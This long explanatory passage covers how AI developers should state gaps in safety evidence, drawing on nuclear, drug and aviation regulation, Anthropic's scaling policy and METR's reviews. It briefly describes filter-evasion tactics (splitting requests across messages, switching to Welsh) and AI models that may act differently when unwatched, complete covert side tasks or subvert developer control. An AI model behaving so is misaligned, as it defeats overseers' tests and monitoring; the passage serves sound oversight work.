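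Each remedy needs its own search for gaps. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay and then have to consider what happens if that system fails.

A doubt that remains after all this is a residual doubt. An applicant can reasonably accept one if the harm would be small, or very unlikely, and further work would cost far more than it could be worth. Accepting one may also be reasonable when there is a good way to limit the harm if the doubt proves correct. The FDA, for instance, may look more favourably on a drug with serious risks if patients can tell early whether it is helping, because those who get no benefit can stop taking it.

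For each unresolved doubt, the safety case should record what would happen if the doubt were justified, how likely that is, why the applicant stopped investigating, who accepted the risk and what new information would be reason to reopen the question. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether someone weighed the doubt and accepted it or everyone forgot about it.

Residual doubts also add up, even when each one is small, so someone has to consider the whole list as well as each item.

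### Untested, unclear, failed or untestable

Applicants tend to describe very different situations with the same phrase, such as "further work is needed". A reviewer needs to know which of these applies:

| Status | How the developer might state it | What the reviewer will ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | "Nobody has tested filter 7 in Portuguese." | Will customers write in Portuguese? |
| Tested, with an unclear result | "In Spanish, 2 of 40 harmful requests got through (95% interval: 0.6% to 17%)." | How large a test would settle it? |
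| Tested and failed | "When testers spread requests over several messages, 93 of 300 got through. The limit is 5%." | What did the developer change or restrict? |
| Not testable today | "We have no test that shows whether the model would behave differently if it were sure nobody was watching." | What indirect evidence is there? |

"There is no evidence that the filter fails in Portuguese" is true if nobody has tested it in Portuguese, but it sounds like a good test result. "No evidence" could also describe the result of the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, which was too small to rule out a large effect. The phrase is safe only when the applicant also states how thoroughly anyone has looked.

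A failed test belongs on the list of gaps because it limits the conclusion. Calling it "an area for further evaluation" would be misleading, since the developer already knows that the filter doesn't work in the tested conditions.

The label "not testable today" deserves the most suspicion. The applicant should describe the experiment that would answer the question and explain what prevents it. If the obstacle is that it would take two months or cost £200,000, the right label is "not tested". "Not testable today" does fit a failure so rare that no practical test could observe it.

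### Ranking gaps by their effect on the decision

Haddon-Cave found that safety cases often gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. An applicant can avoid this by asking, for each gap, whether the worst plausible answer would reverse the decision, change its conditions or make no difference.

Sometimes a simple calculation is enough. Suppose that the limit is 5.0% and that the filter let through 3.0% of harmful requests in a large test. The test contained no Portuguese, and about 8% of customers' harmful requests are in Portuguese. If x is the share of those that get through, and the other 92% behave as they did in the test, the overall rate is:

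0.92 × 3.0% + 0.08 × x

This reaches 5.0% when x is 28%. The filter would have to do about nine times worse in Portuguese than in the test to break the limit. That is plausible for an untested language, so the gap could reverse the decision.

If 0.5% of harmful requests were in Welsh and the filter missed all of them, the overall miss rate would rise only to about 3.5%, so the Welsh gap is not urgent for ordinary customers.

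This reasoning doesn't apply to a deliberate attacker, who can choose the language. If requests in Welsh always get through, anyone with a translation tool can use Welsh, however few customers speak it. For attacks, the developer should rank a gap by how easily someone could find and use it, and by the harm they could then do. The Welsh gap might rank near the top.

It usually makes sense to start with gaps that could reverse the decision and are quick to close. For example, an afternoon of testing in Portuguese might save the developer and the reviewer weeks of argument.

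### The gap register

A gap register is a table that lists each known gap with its effect on the conclusion, the interim measure, the owner and the date. It is also useful to include the status. Here is one for the filter, again with invented details, in order of importance:

| No. | Gap and status | Effect on the conclusion | Interim measure | Owner | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests spread over several messages. Tested and failed: 93 of 300 got through. | The claim is false for conversations. | The release covers only a search tool that takes one question and keeps no history. | Product manager | Before any release of a chat product |
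| 2 | Requests in Portuguese. Not tested. | If more than 28% get through, the overall rate exceeds the 5.0% limit. | The service rejects requests in Portuguese. | Head of filters | 30 June |
| 3 | Whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Not testable today. | The model may refuse fewer requests in real use than it did in tests. | Staff compare a weekly sample of real responses with the test results. | Head of safety | Review on 1 December |
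| 4 | Requests in Spanish, about 3% of the total. Unclear: 2 of 40 got through. | At worst, the overall rate rises by about 0.4 percentage points and stays within the limit. | None | Head of filters | 31 July |

The "effect" column takes the most thought, and authors are often tempted to write "low" or "moderate" in it. A reviewer can check the figure of 28% but not the word "moderate". If the author can't state the effect of a gap, they probably haven't explained how the evidence supports the claim.

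Every interim measure, such as "the service rejects requests in Portuguese", is also a claim, so it needs its own row in the evidence register, with a label that shows whether anyone has tested it. The Nimrod's safety case relied on a fire suppression system that did not exist, and an untested measure in a gap register could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

The owner should be a named person or a post that one person holds, rather than "the safety team", so that someone specific has to answer for it if nothing happens. The reviewer needs the date to know when to expect an answer or another decision. Writing a promise of future evidence that a regulator can enforce is a separate problem.

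### Three official formats

Regulators differ on where a submission should state its gaps. Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) use principle SC.5, which says a safety case should identify areas of optimism and uncertainty as well as its strengths. ONR expects the operator to identify potential weaknesses clearly, for example in the summary or main conclusions, and to state what it has done or could do about each one. The operator should also explain how it is dealing with any unresolved issue that matters for safety.

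The principle covers uncertainty about the plant, such as hidden defects in the metal, and about the analysis, such as whether a computer program is accurate. Operators should offset uncertainty with conservatism, meaning assumptions that make the result look worse than it probably is. Inspectors have found that some operators then count the same safety margin twice. For example, an AI developer might add one percentage point to its failure rate to allow for grading mistakes, and later argue that this point also covers the languages it didn't test. If the graders did make that many mistakes, no margin would remain for the untested languages.

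SC.5 also warns against undue pessimism. If an operator makes extreme assumptions about a minor fault and realistic ones about a serious fault, the minor one can look worse, and managers may spend money on the wrong fault.

American drug reviewers put each gap beside the conclusion it affects. A 2012 law requires the FDA to use a structured framework to weigh a drug's benefits and risks, and the agency uses a table. The rows cover the disease, the existing treatments, the benefit, and the risk and how to manage it. One column is headed "Evidence and Uncertainties" and the next "Conclusions and Reasons".

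For an imaginary drug, the first column of the risk row might list liver damage in 2 of 3,000 patients and note that the trials followed nobody for more than a year. The second might contain the conclusion that the benefit outweighs this risk in severe disease, provided patients have regular blood tests. A reader can see that the conclusion depends on no more than a year of follow-up. But evidence and uncertainty share a column, so a writer can bury a brief mention of a gap in a long description of the trials.

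In the European Union, a company that applies to market a drug submits a risk management plan, which divides safety concerns into important identified risks, important potential risks and missing information, a separate category for gaps. If an imaginary painkiller caused stomach bleeding in trials, that would be an identified risk. Kidney damage seen only in animals might be a potential risk, and missing information might include the drug's safety in people with liver disease.

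The European Medicines Agency's guidance keeps this last category fairly narrow. A group left out of a company's trials should be listed only if there is reason to expect that such patients will take the drug and that its safety might differ in them. Without this limit, every plan would list dozens of groups, and readers would soon skip them.

An AI developer could combine the three formats without much extra work. The gap register would serve as the list of missing information, the main text would state each claim's gaps beside it, and the summary would include every gap that could change the decision. A reviewer who read only the summary of the filter's submission would then know that the filter fails in conversations.

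### How disclosure fails

An applicant can mention every gap and still leave the reviewer with the wrong impression, most often by using boilerplate caveats such as "performance may vary in real-world conditions". If another company could paste a caveat into its own submission unchanged, the caveat gives the reviewer no information about this product.

Another way is to put the gap where decision-makers won't read it. An applicant might describe the filter as effective in the summary of a 300-page submission and accurately report its failure in conversations only on page 240, in an annex on test methods. The applicant could later prove that it disclosed the failure, but the people who approved the release wouldn't have known about it.

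A long list of limitations can also hide the important ones. If the failure in conversations is number 37 of 60, between notes on dates and spelling, a busy reviewer will probably miss it. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases were too long and full of impenetrable detail, sometimes to justify the contractor's invoice. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" and making them more focused and proportionate.

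The Office for Nuclear Regulation describes a "good news culture" in some safety cases, in which authors play down difficulties or argue them away. They may also move a problem they should have solved into a list of future actions with no firm dates.

Tim Kelly, who developed the six-step method for building safety cases, described seven traps in a 2008 article, *Are Safety Cases Working?*. Haddon-Cave thought the article should be compulsory reading for many of the people who produce safety cases. The trap most relevant to gaps is the "apologetic safety case", which follows the pattern "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because…". The Military Aviation Authority explains that this tends to happen when engineers finish the design before anyone writes the safety case. By then a redesign would cost too much, so the writers make the best argument they can from the existing evidence.

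An apology can read like a sound restriction. "The filter fails in conversations, but that's acceptable because most customers ask only one question" is an apology, since nothing prevents a customer from asking a second question. "The filter fails in conversations, so we're releasing only a tool that keeps no history" is a restriction because it changes what the customer can do. A reviewer should check whether the reason after "because" is a fact about the system or only a hope about how people will use it, and whether the applicant seriously considered a redesign.

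Kelly also warned about "the approximation to the truth", where an author writes that the project has acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and cites the hazard log, although the log doesn't fully support the claim. For the Nimrod, 40% of the hazards were still open. Reviewers can guard against this by counting the open hazards in the log.

The other five traps make it less likely that anyone will notice a gap:

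- In the document-centric view, the team's aim is to produce a document, and it stops once it has one.
- A prescriptive safety case copies the structure of earlier ones, so the authors consider only the issues that already have a heading.
- "Shelf-ware" is a safety case that nobody consults after approval. Staff had full access to the Nimrod's from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.
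- An imbalance of skills arises when an organisation has people who can write a safety case but nobody who can challenge one.
- The illusion of pictures is the overconfidence that people get from large, colourful diagrams.

### One gap, stated badly and well

Here is a poor statement of the Portuguese gap:

> Like all AI systems, the filter may perform differently across languages and contexts. We take this limitation seriously, and further evaluation is under way.

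Nothing in it is false, but a reviewer can't tell which language is untested, how many requests are affected, whether the gap could break the limit or what the developer is doing in the meantime. "Further evaluation is under way" could mean a test planned for next week or one that somebody only hopes to run.

A better version is longer, but only by a few lines:

> Nobody has tested filter 7 in Portuguese, the language of about 8% of our customers' harmful requests. If more than 28% of those got through, the overall rate would exceed the 5.0% limit. The service rejects requests in Portuguese until we have tested the filter. In a test on 18 May, it rejected 492 of 500. The head of filters is responsible for testing the filter in Portuguese by 30 June.

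The reviewer can check and use each of these statements. For example, the language check missed 8 of the 500 requests in the May test. If it misses real requests at the same rate, and the filter stops none of them, they would add only about 0.13 percentage points to the overall rate. The reviewer might still ask whether someone could avoid the check by mixing Portuguese with English. That is a new defeater, and the developer could test it in a day.

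## Handling promised evidence and later changes

A reviewer who learns that nobody has tested the filter in Portuguese still has to decide how to handle the gap. The developer has promised a test by 30 June, but even with a precise date, a promise is only an intention. Evidence delivered on time can also go out of date, because developers keep changing the product after the test.

### What a reviewer can do about a gap

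The reviewer can refuse permission, allow a narrower use, require an interim measure, or approve on condition that the evidence follows.

Refusing approval makes most sense when the gap in the evidence could hide serious, irreversible harm, or when the applicant could close it in a few weeks. Refusal also keeps the applicant motivated to close the gap, because it needs the evidence to sell its product. Once the product is approved, the company has little to gain from the evidence, and a bad result could take the product off the market. But refusal means that people who would have benefited from the product go without it in the meantime.

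A narrower use is better when the evidence is good for some users and thin for others. The FDA can approve a drug only for certain patients, or at a lower dose that keeps most of the benefit with less risk. The restriction has to hold in practice, though. American doctors can legally prescribe a drug for uses that aren't on its label, whereas an AI developer can switch off a feature on its own servers.

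An interim measure allows the full proposed use, with extra protection, while evidence is still missing. For example, an employee might approve each email before an AI model sends it, until the developer has finished testing its automatic monitor. This is an attractive option if the measure works regardless of what the missing evidence shows. But employees who approve 400 harmless emails a day will soon stop reading them, so the measure needs an end date.

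Conditional approval is easiest to defend when only real use can supply the evidence, as with very rare side effects, or when waiting would do harm. Suppose 10,000 new patients a year would take a drug, and the reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance that it works. Each year of waiting deprives an expected 7,000 people of a working treatment, while each year of approval without proof gives an expected 3,000 people a useless one. Approving early may be the better choice if the disease is fatal and has no other treatment, but it may not be if the drug has severe side effects. The balance also depends on whether the promised trial finishes on time. If it takes five years instead of three, the expected number of people given a useless drug rises from 9,000 to 15,000.

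### Writing a promise that someone can check

The Office for Nuclear Regulation criticises the open-ended "forward action plan", which is the opposite of a checkable promise. An AI developer might write, "We will continue to evaluate the filter in additional languages and strengthen it as needed." No later event could show that the developer had broken this promise.

Here is a promise about the same gap that a reviewer could enforce:

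> The head of filters will send the regulator the result of a Portuguese test of filter 7 by 30 June, whatever the outcome. The test will use 1,000 harmful requests and follow the plan we sent on 2 June, which includes the decision rule. The service will reject requests in Portuguese until the regulator agrees in writing to lift the restriction. If the result is late, we will explain the delay and propose a new date within five working days. If the filter fails or the result is unclear, we will not offer the service in Portuguese until a new filter has passed the same test on fresh requests.

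A developer that promises evidence must deliver a result, and starting a test or holding a meeting about one doesn't satisfy the promise. The promise also specifies an owner, a date and an interim protection, much as a gap register does, along with what happens if the result is late or bad. Applicants tend to leave out this last item, perhaps because it is unpleasant to write.

A company should calculate the date by which it promises evidence. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the FDA advised a target of two to four years after approval for follow-up cancer trials, because those that confirmed a benefit had taken a median of 3.1 years. It wanted companies to base the date on factors such as how fast hospitals would join the trial and patients would enrol. If a trial needs 600 patients, enrols 25 a month and follows each for a year, it will take at least three years, so the company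 should not promise the result in two.

What happens by default matters even more. In the filter example, if everyone forgets the promise, the service keeps rejecting Portuguese and the developer loses customers, so the developer has a reason to deliver the evidence. An approval that expires unless the evidence arrives gives the developer the same reason. If the developer could instead offer the service in Portuguese until the regulator objected, it would lose nothing by forgetting.

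### The record of accelerated drug approvals

Since 1992 the US FDA has been able to grant "accelerated approval" to some drugs for serious diseases before anyone has shown that patients live longer or feel better. The company may rely on a substitute measure, such as the shrinking of a tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict one of these benefits. It must then run a confirmatory trial to provide the promised evidence, usually while the drug is on sale.

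*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, covers the 278 applications to which the FDA's drug centre granted accelerated approval up to the end of 2021. In May 2022, 104 of them still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four had trials running between five and almost 12 years late. The 35 late applications were for 18 drugs. Some of those drugs may well work, but this had not been confirmed when the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent over $18 billion on them from 2018 to 2021.

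A third of the unfinished applications were late, and the other 69 were on time only in the sense that their deadlines hadn't passed. Only trials that are already finished or due can show how often companies keep their promises. A study described by the medical news site HCPLive found that 54 of 100 such trials were late as of September 2021. Half of the late trials had since finished, typically a year after the deadline. Another 24 were still unfinished, a median of 1.8 years past their deadlines, according to ConsultantLive, which also reports that 46% of the cancer trials and 93% of the others were late. The 93% figure comes from only about 16 trials, and the researchers couldn't identify the reasons for the delays.

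Companies or the FDA had withdrawn 13% of all accelerated approvals by the time of the inspector general's report, and half of those withdrawals had happened since January 2021. So the condition does have some effect, though this can take years.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA more power to ensure that a confirmatory trial is under way before approval and required companies to report progress every six months, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Starting the trial early should help, because patients have little reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo once their doctor can prescribe the drug. Both sets of figures above predate the change, so they can't show whether it has worked.

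In a later review of 24 accelerated approvals, HHS OIG had concerns about three. The FDA approved all three despite doubts among its own reviewers or outside advisers, and for two of them it considered analyses that weren't in the company's original plan. Two of the three drugs are now off the market. OIG called the confirmatory trial the FDA's "primary guardrail" but said it "has been limited in execution" (quoted in Pharmacy Times, 2025).

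Someone reviewing an AI model could apply the 2022 reform directly by asking that the promised test be running and its first progress report submitted by the day of the decision.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Products given accelerated approval were on the market before the promised evidence arrived. The Boeing 737 MAX had a different problem, because its design changed and the submission was not updated to match.

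The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing compensated with flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when both the angle to the airflow and the g-force were high. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

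In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds after test flights revealed handling problems at those speeds. The company removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. A false reading from a single sensor could now trigger MCAS, and the system could activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

In 2020, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reconstructed what the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had known about MCAS. Boeing had presented MCAS as a change to an existing system that would operate only in limited conditions, so the FAA paid it little attention. Boeing didn't submit certification documents detailing the 2016 revision. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the revision, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not.

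The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not updated its certification documents as MCAS changed. It also found that separate groups had received fragments of information about the system, which made its significance hard to see.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that when Boeing used a simulator to study how pilots would cope with MCAS acting by mistake, it left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would trigger. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings led MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

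Some of the regulator's staff knew about the change to MCAS, but it never reached the documents that their colleagues relied on. Keeping the same name added to the problem, since "MCAS" meant one thing in 2015 and something much more powerful in 2017. An AI developer could easily repeat this by loosening the settings of "filter 7" and still calling it filter 7. A submission should therefore record the settings that matter for safety as well as the name, and list each change as "from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees" rather than "minor revision".

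### Which changes to an AI system void a result

A change can void a result as evidence about the version now on sale, and different changes affect different results:

| Change | Earlier results in doubt |
|---|---|
| Further training, even for an unrelated purpose | How often the model refuses harmful requests, and any claim that it lacks a skill |
| A new filter, or a different setting on the old one | The share of harmful requests that get through. Tests with the filter off still stand. |
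| New standing instructions | Refusals, and how the model behaves in long conversations |
| A new tool, such as web search or the ability to run code | Any claim that the model lacks a skill, and tests of how it acts unsupervised |
| New access, such as letting customers retrain the model | Almost everything that relies on refusals or on limits to the model's skill |
| None, but somebody publishes a way past the filter | "Our testers found no way past the filter" |

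The last row is easy to miss because nothing in the product has changed. Claims about attackers depend on what attackers know, which can change suddenly.

Claims that a model can't do something are the most likely to become false when the model is updated. If model 3.0 solved a hard hacking puzzle in March, version 3.1 can probably solve it too, but if 3.0 failed, 3.1 might succeed with just a little more training or a better tool.

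### Carrying a result over from one version to the next

If the test is automatic, the developer should run it again. This usually costs less than writing a convincing argument that it isn't necessary.

Some tests, such as an eight-week laboratory trial with human volunteers, are too slow to repeat for every checkpoint (a version of the model saved during development). Anthropic (2026) complains that more powerful models are available before such studies finish. The developer then needs a quicker test, run on both the old and new versions, to show that they differ too little to matter.

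Suppose volunteers using version A did no better in the laboratory than volunteers without it, and the developer wants to apply this result to version B. The developer gives both versions the same 400 questions about laboratory problems. Before looking at the answers, it decides to repeat the human trial unless it can rule out an improvement of five percentage points or more from version A to version B.

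A answers 200 questions correctly and B answers 212. B alone is right on 30 questions, and A alone on 18. If *b* and *c* are those two counts and *n* is the number of questions, then:

difference = (b − c)/n = 12/400 = 3.0 percentage points

standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 1.7 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 6.4 points. The difference isn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two versions perform the same. The data are compatible with an improvement of 6.4 points, which is over the limit, so the result doesn't carry over.

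With 1,600 questions and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 1.3 and 4.7 points. The difference would be statistically significant, but the result would carry over because the whole interval is below five points. The developer needs to know whether the difference could be large enough to matter, which a significance test doesn't show because it only tests for any difference at all.

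The bridge also assumes that the questions track whatever made the difference in the laboratory, which no amount of data from the quick test can establish. If B has learned to interpret photographs of cell cultures and the questions are all text, the test will not measure that ability. The developer should list what changed between the versions and check that the quick test covers each change. The test must also be hard enough to show an improvement. If A already scores 99%, B can hardly do better, and Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly.

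Small changes can also add up. If each version is allowed to be almost five points better than the last, then after ten updates the model could be nearly 50 points better than the one in the human trial without failing a check. The Office for Nuclear Regulation finds the same fault in safety cases that consider modifications to a plant individually but not their cumulative effect. Comparing every new version with the one originally tested would catch this cumulative change.

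### What should trigger an update

British nuclear operators must keep the safety case up to date with modifications, new research, incidents at their own site or elsewhere, and the results of periodic reviews. They must also change the operating instructions and training to match. The safety case must state how long it is valid.

For an AI system, the best triggers for an update are events that an engineer can recognise without judging their importance. These would include any further training of the model, any change to the filter's settings, any new tool and the first confirmed way past a safeguard. A fixed expiry date covers whatever the list leaves out. Most updates could be short, perhaps a line stating which results still stand and why.

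The triggers for new analysis in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* have become less mechanical. In 2024 the policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the resources behind a model, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Under the current version, from July 2026, Anthropic publishes a new analysis between its regular reports when it releases a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. For a model used only internally, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the risks significantly exceed those it has analysed publicly.

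Compute was a crude measure, and a judgement can consider more factors. But the 30 days begin only when the company reaches its conclusion, so a slow assessment postpones the deadline. These triggers also concern more capable or riskier models, so if Anthropic weakened a safeguard on an existing model, it would generally disclose this in its next regular report, which could be months away.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

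Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the best-known example of a developer's promises about safety evidence that doesn't exist yet. When Anthropic introduced it in 2023, the policy required the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of capability. As late as version 2.2 (2025), it was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that the company would pause if it couldn't build those safeguards in time.

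Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. The company's plans go into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments", although the company will publicly grade its progress. It publishes its assessments in risk reports every three to six months.

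Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In one, it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, and no strong argument yet that catastrophic risk is contained. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own protections are worse than theirs. Anthropic decides whether either situation applies, and expects to often lack the information to tell.

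Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also found the capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models had clearly come close to some of them, but it couldn't tell from its tests whether they had crossed them. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the purpose of the policy.

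The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is blunter in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he reads the policy as no longer committing Anthropic to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, started out negative and became more favourable. They point out that the old pledge was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. They add that the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they value the risk reports, especially for covering some models the public can't use.

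Even so, Williams and Freund think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have drawn more attention to the danger than a report of high risk will. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances.

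The old pledge had a consequence but lacked a condition that anyone could check. Some of the roadmap's goals are easy to check, but the company faces only embarrassment if it misses them. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had met two of the goals by launching ambitious research projects on security and completing an internal report on data retention. Both count as measured results, but launching a project doesn't show that security has improved. Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

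People notice when a company breaks a precise commitment. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may have been sensible, but the change also shows how easily a company can move a deadline it set for itself. Anthropic also revised its threshold for a "highly capable" model in April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold has been difficult to define.

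One of the July changes is a clear improvement. Version 3.0 called for each risk report to describe the safeguards "we are implementing", which could cover both finished systems and plans. The current version calls for those "we have implemented as of the coverage date", a date no more than 30 days before publication.

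## Independent review and the incentives to be open

Anthropic grades its own progress on its safety goals, and most of the evidence in any developer's submission comes from the developer's own tests. An outside assessor can check that evidence if the developer shares its records, and the public benefits if the assessor can publish the findings. Developers have several reasons to resist sharing their records and letting assessors publish.

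### What an independent assessor does

The British Independent Safety Assurance Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) explains how an independent assessor should plan the assessment.

The assessor first decides how closely to examine the safety case, based on how much harm the system could do and how likely the case is to contain serious mistakes. Mistakes are more likely with new technology, a complicated design, or authors who have written weak safety cases before. Inexperienced authors make mistakes because the work is unfamiliar, and very experienced ones because they are complacent. The assessor can't rely only on the applicant's own estimate of the risk, because one large mistake could make a dangerous system look almost harmless.

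The plan then sets the coverage (how many strands of the argument the assessor will examine) and the depth (how far to follow each one). For the filter, the assessor would confirm in a shallow check that the claim cites test log 14, and in a deep check would also open the log and count the 412 blocked requests.

Few assessors have time to check every result in depth. Suppose the evidence register contains 200 measured results, and the assessor traces 30 of them, chosen at random, back to the raw records. If 20 of the 200 are wrong, there is a 97% chance that the sample includes at least one wrong result. If only two are wrong, the chance falls to 28%. Random sampling is good at detecting general carelessness but can easily miss a single false statement, so the assessor should check every result that could reverse the decision and sample the rest.

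The assessor should also repeat the most important tests with new test material. Suppose the developer reports that 3.0% of harmful requests get past the filter. The assessor writes 200 new requests, and 14 of them (7%) get through. If the true rate were 3.0%, a result that bad would occur less than once in 100 tests. The assessor's requests may have been harder, or the developer may have tuned the filter on its own test set, and the reviewer needs to know in either case.

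None of this will reveal a hazard that the applicant left out. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, observed that auditors follow paper trails and seldom ask whether the safety case is adequate. An auditor can confirm that every entry in the hazard log has a signature without checking whether any hazards are missing. Assessors are more likely to notice omissions if they list the likely hazards before reading the applicant's list and then compare the two.

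The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group recommends that an assessor who disagrees with the applicant raise serious concerns early and informally, because a late finding may force changes when there is no time to make them. The applicant can comment on the assessor's report before it is final, but cannot veto it or insist on changes. The assessor's plan should provide a way to take a concern to more senior managers in exceptional cases.

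### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. It takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies have given it access to models and let it use them for free.

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal critique and samples of test data. METR interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone at the company had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. One draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, partly because Anthropic had since revised its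 report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

METR's next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed with the conclusion but made two major objections. The first was that Anthropic had tested the model's intentions largely in artificial scenarios, which the model might recognise as tests. The second was that Anthropic had very little evidence of the limits of what the model could do unsupervised, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

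METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had reported that the model was much better than earlier ones at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In one of its answers, it told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated this skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the skill but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected mistakes.

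After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommended the first review, which covers the report as originally submitted. Other assessors should do the same, because a reader who sees only the final review learns that the report is now sound but not how much outside help it needed.

The employee survey shows why checking the original records is worthwhile. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. In their first answers, however, three had called this likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, and METR's first review recorded that all had changed their answers.

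METR then reviewed a section of another Anthropic report that relied on the same survey, and this time it saw the questions and a summary of the follow-ups. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also describes other weaknesses in the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%, so an answer from someone who put the chance at 45% would have counted as evidence of safety. The heading of one table referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and suggested that future surveys offer an answer such as "very unlikely" for chances below 1%.

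METR (2026) agreed that the risk of the model automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on evidence that emerged after the release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. That evidence is reassuring about the model, but it can't have justified releasing it. The review came out in May, three months after the report's date, and did not apply to Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview.

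Anthropic had the right to veto both 2026 reviews but didn't use it, though METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Even an unused veto does harm, because readers can't know whether a company has blocked other reviews. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

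Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, but METR can state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

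So far only METR has this much freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the scheme look stronger than it is, because a bank doesn't choose its examiners, and they work for an authority that can order the bank to change. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that experts worry about AI companies choosing their own evaluators. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

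OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
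- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed during its largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

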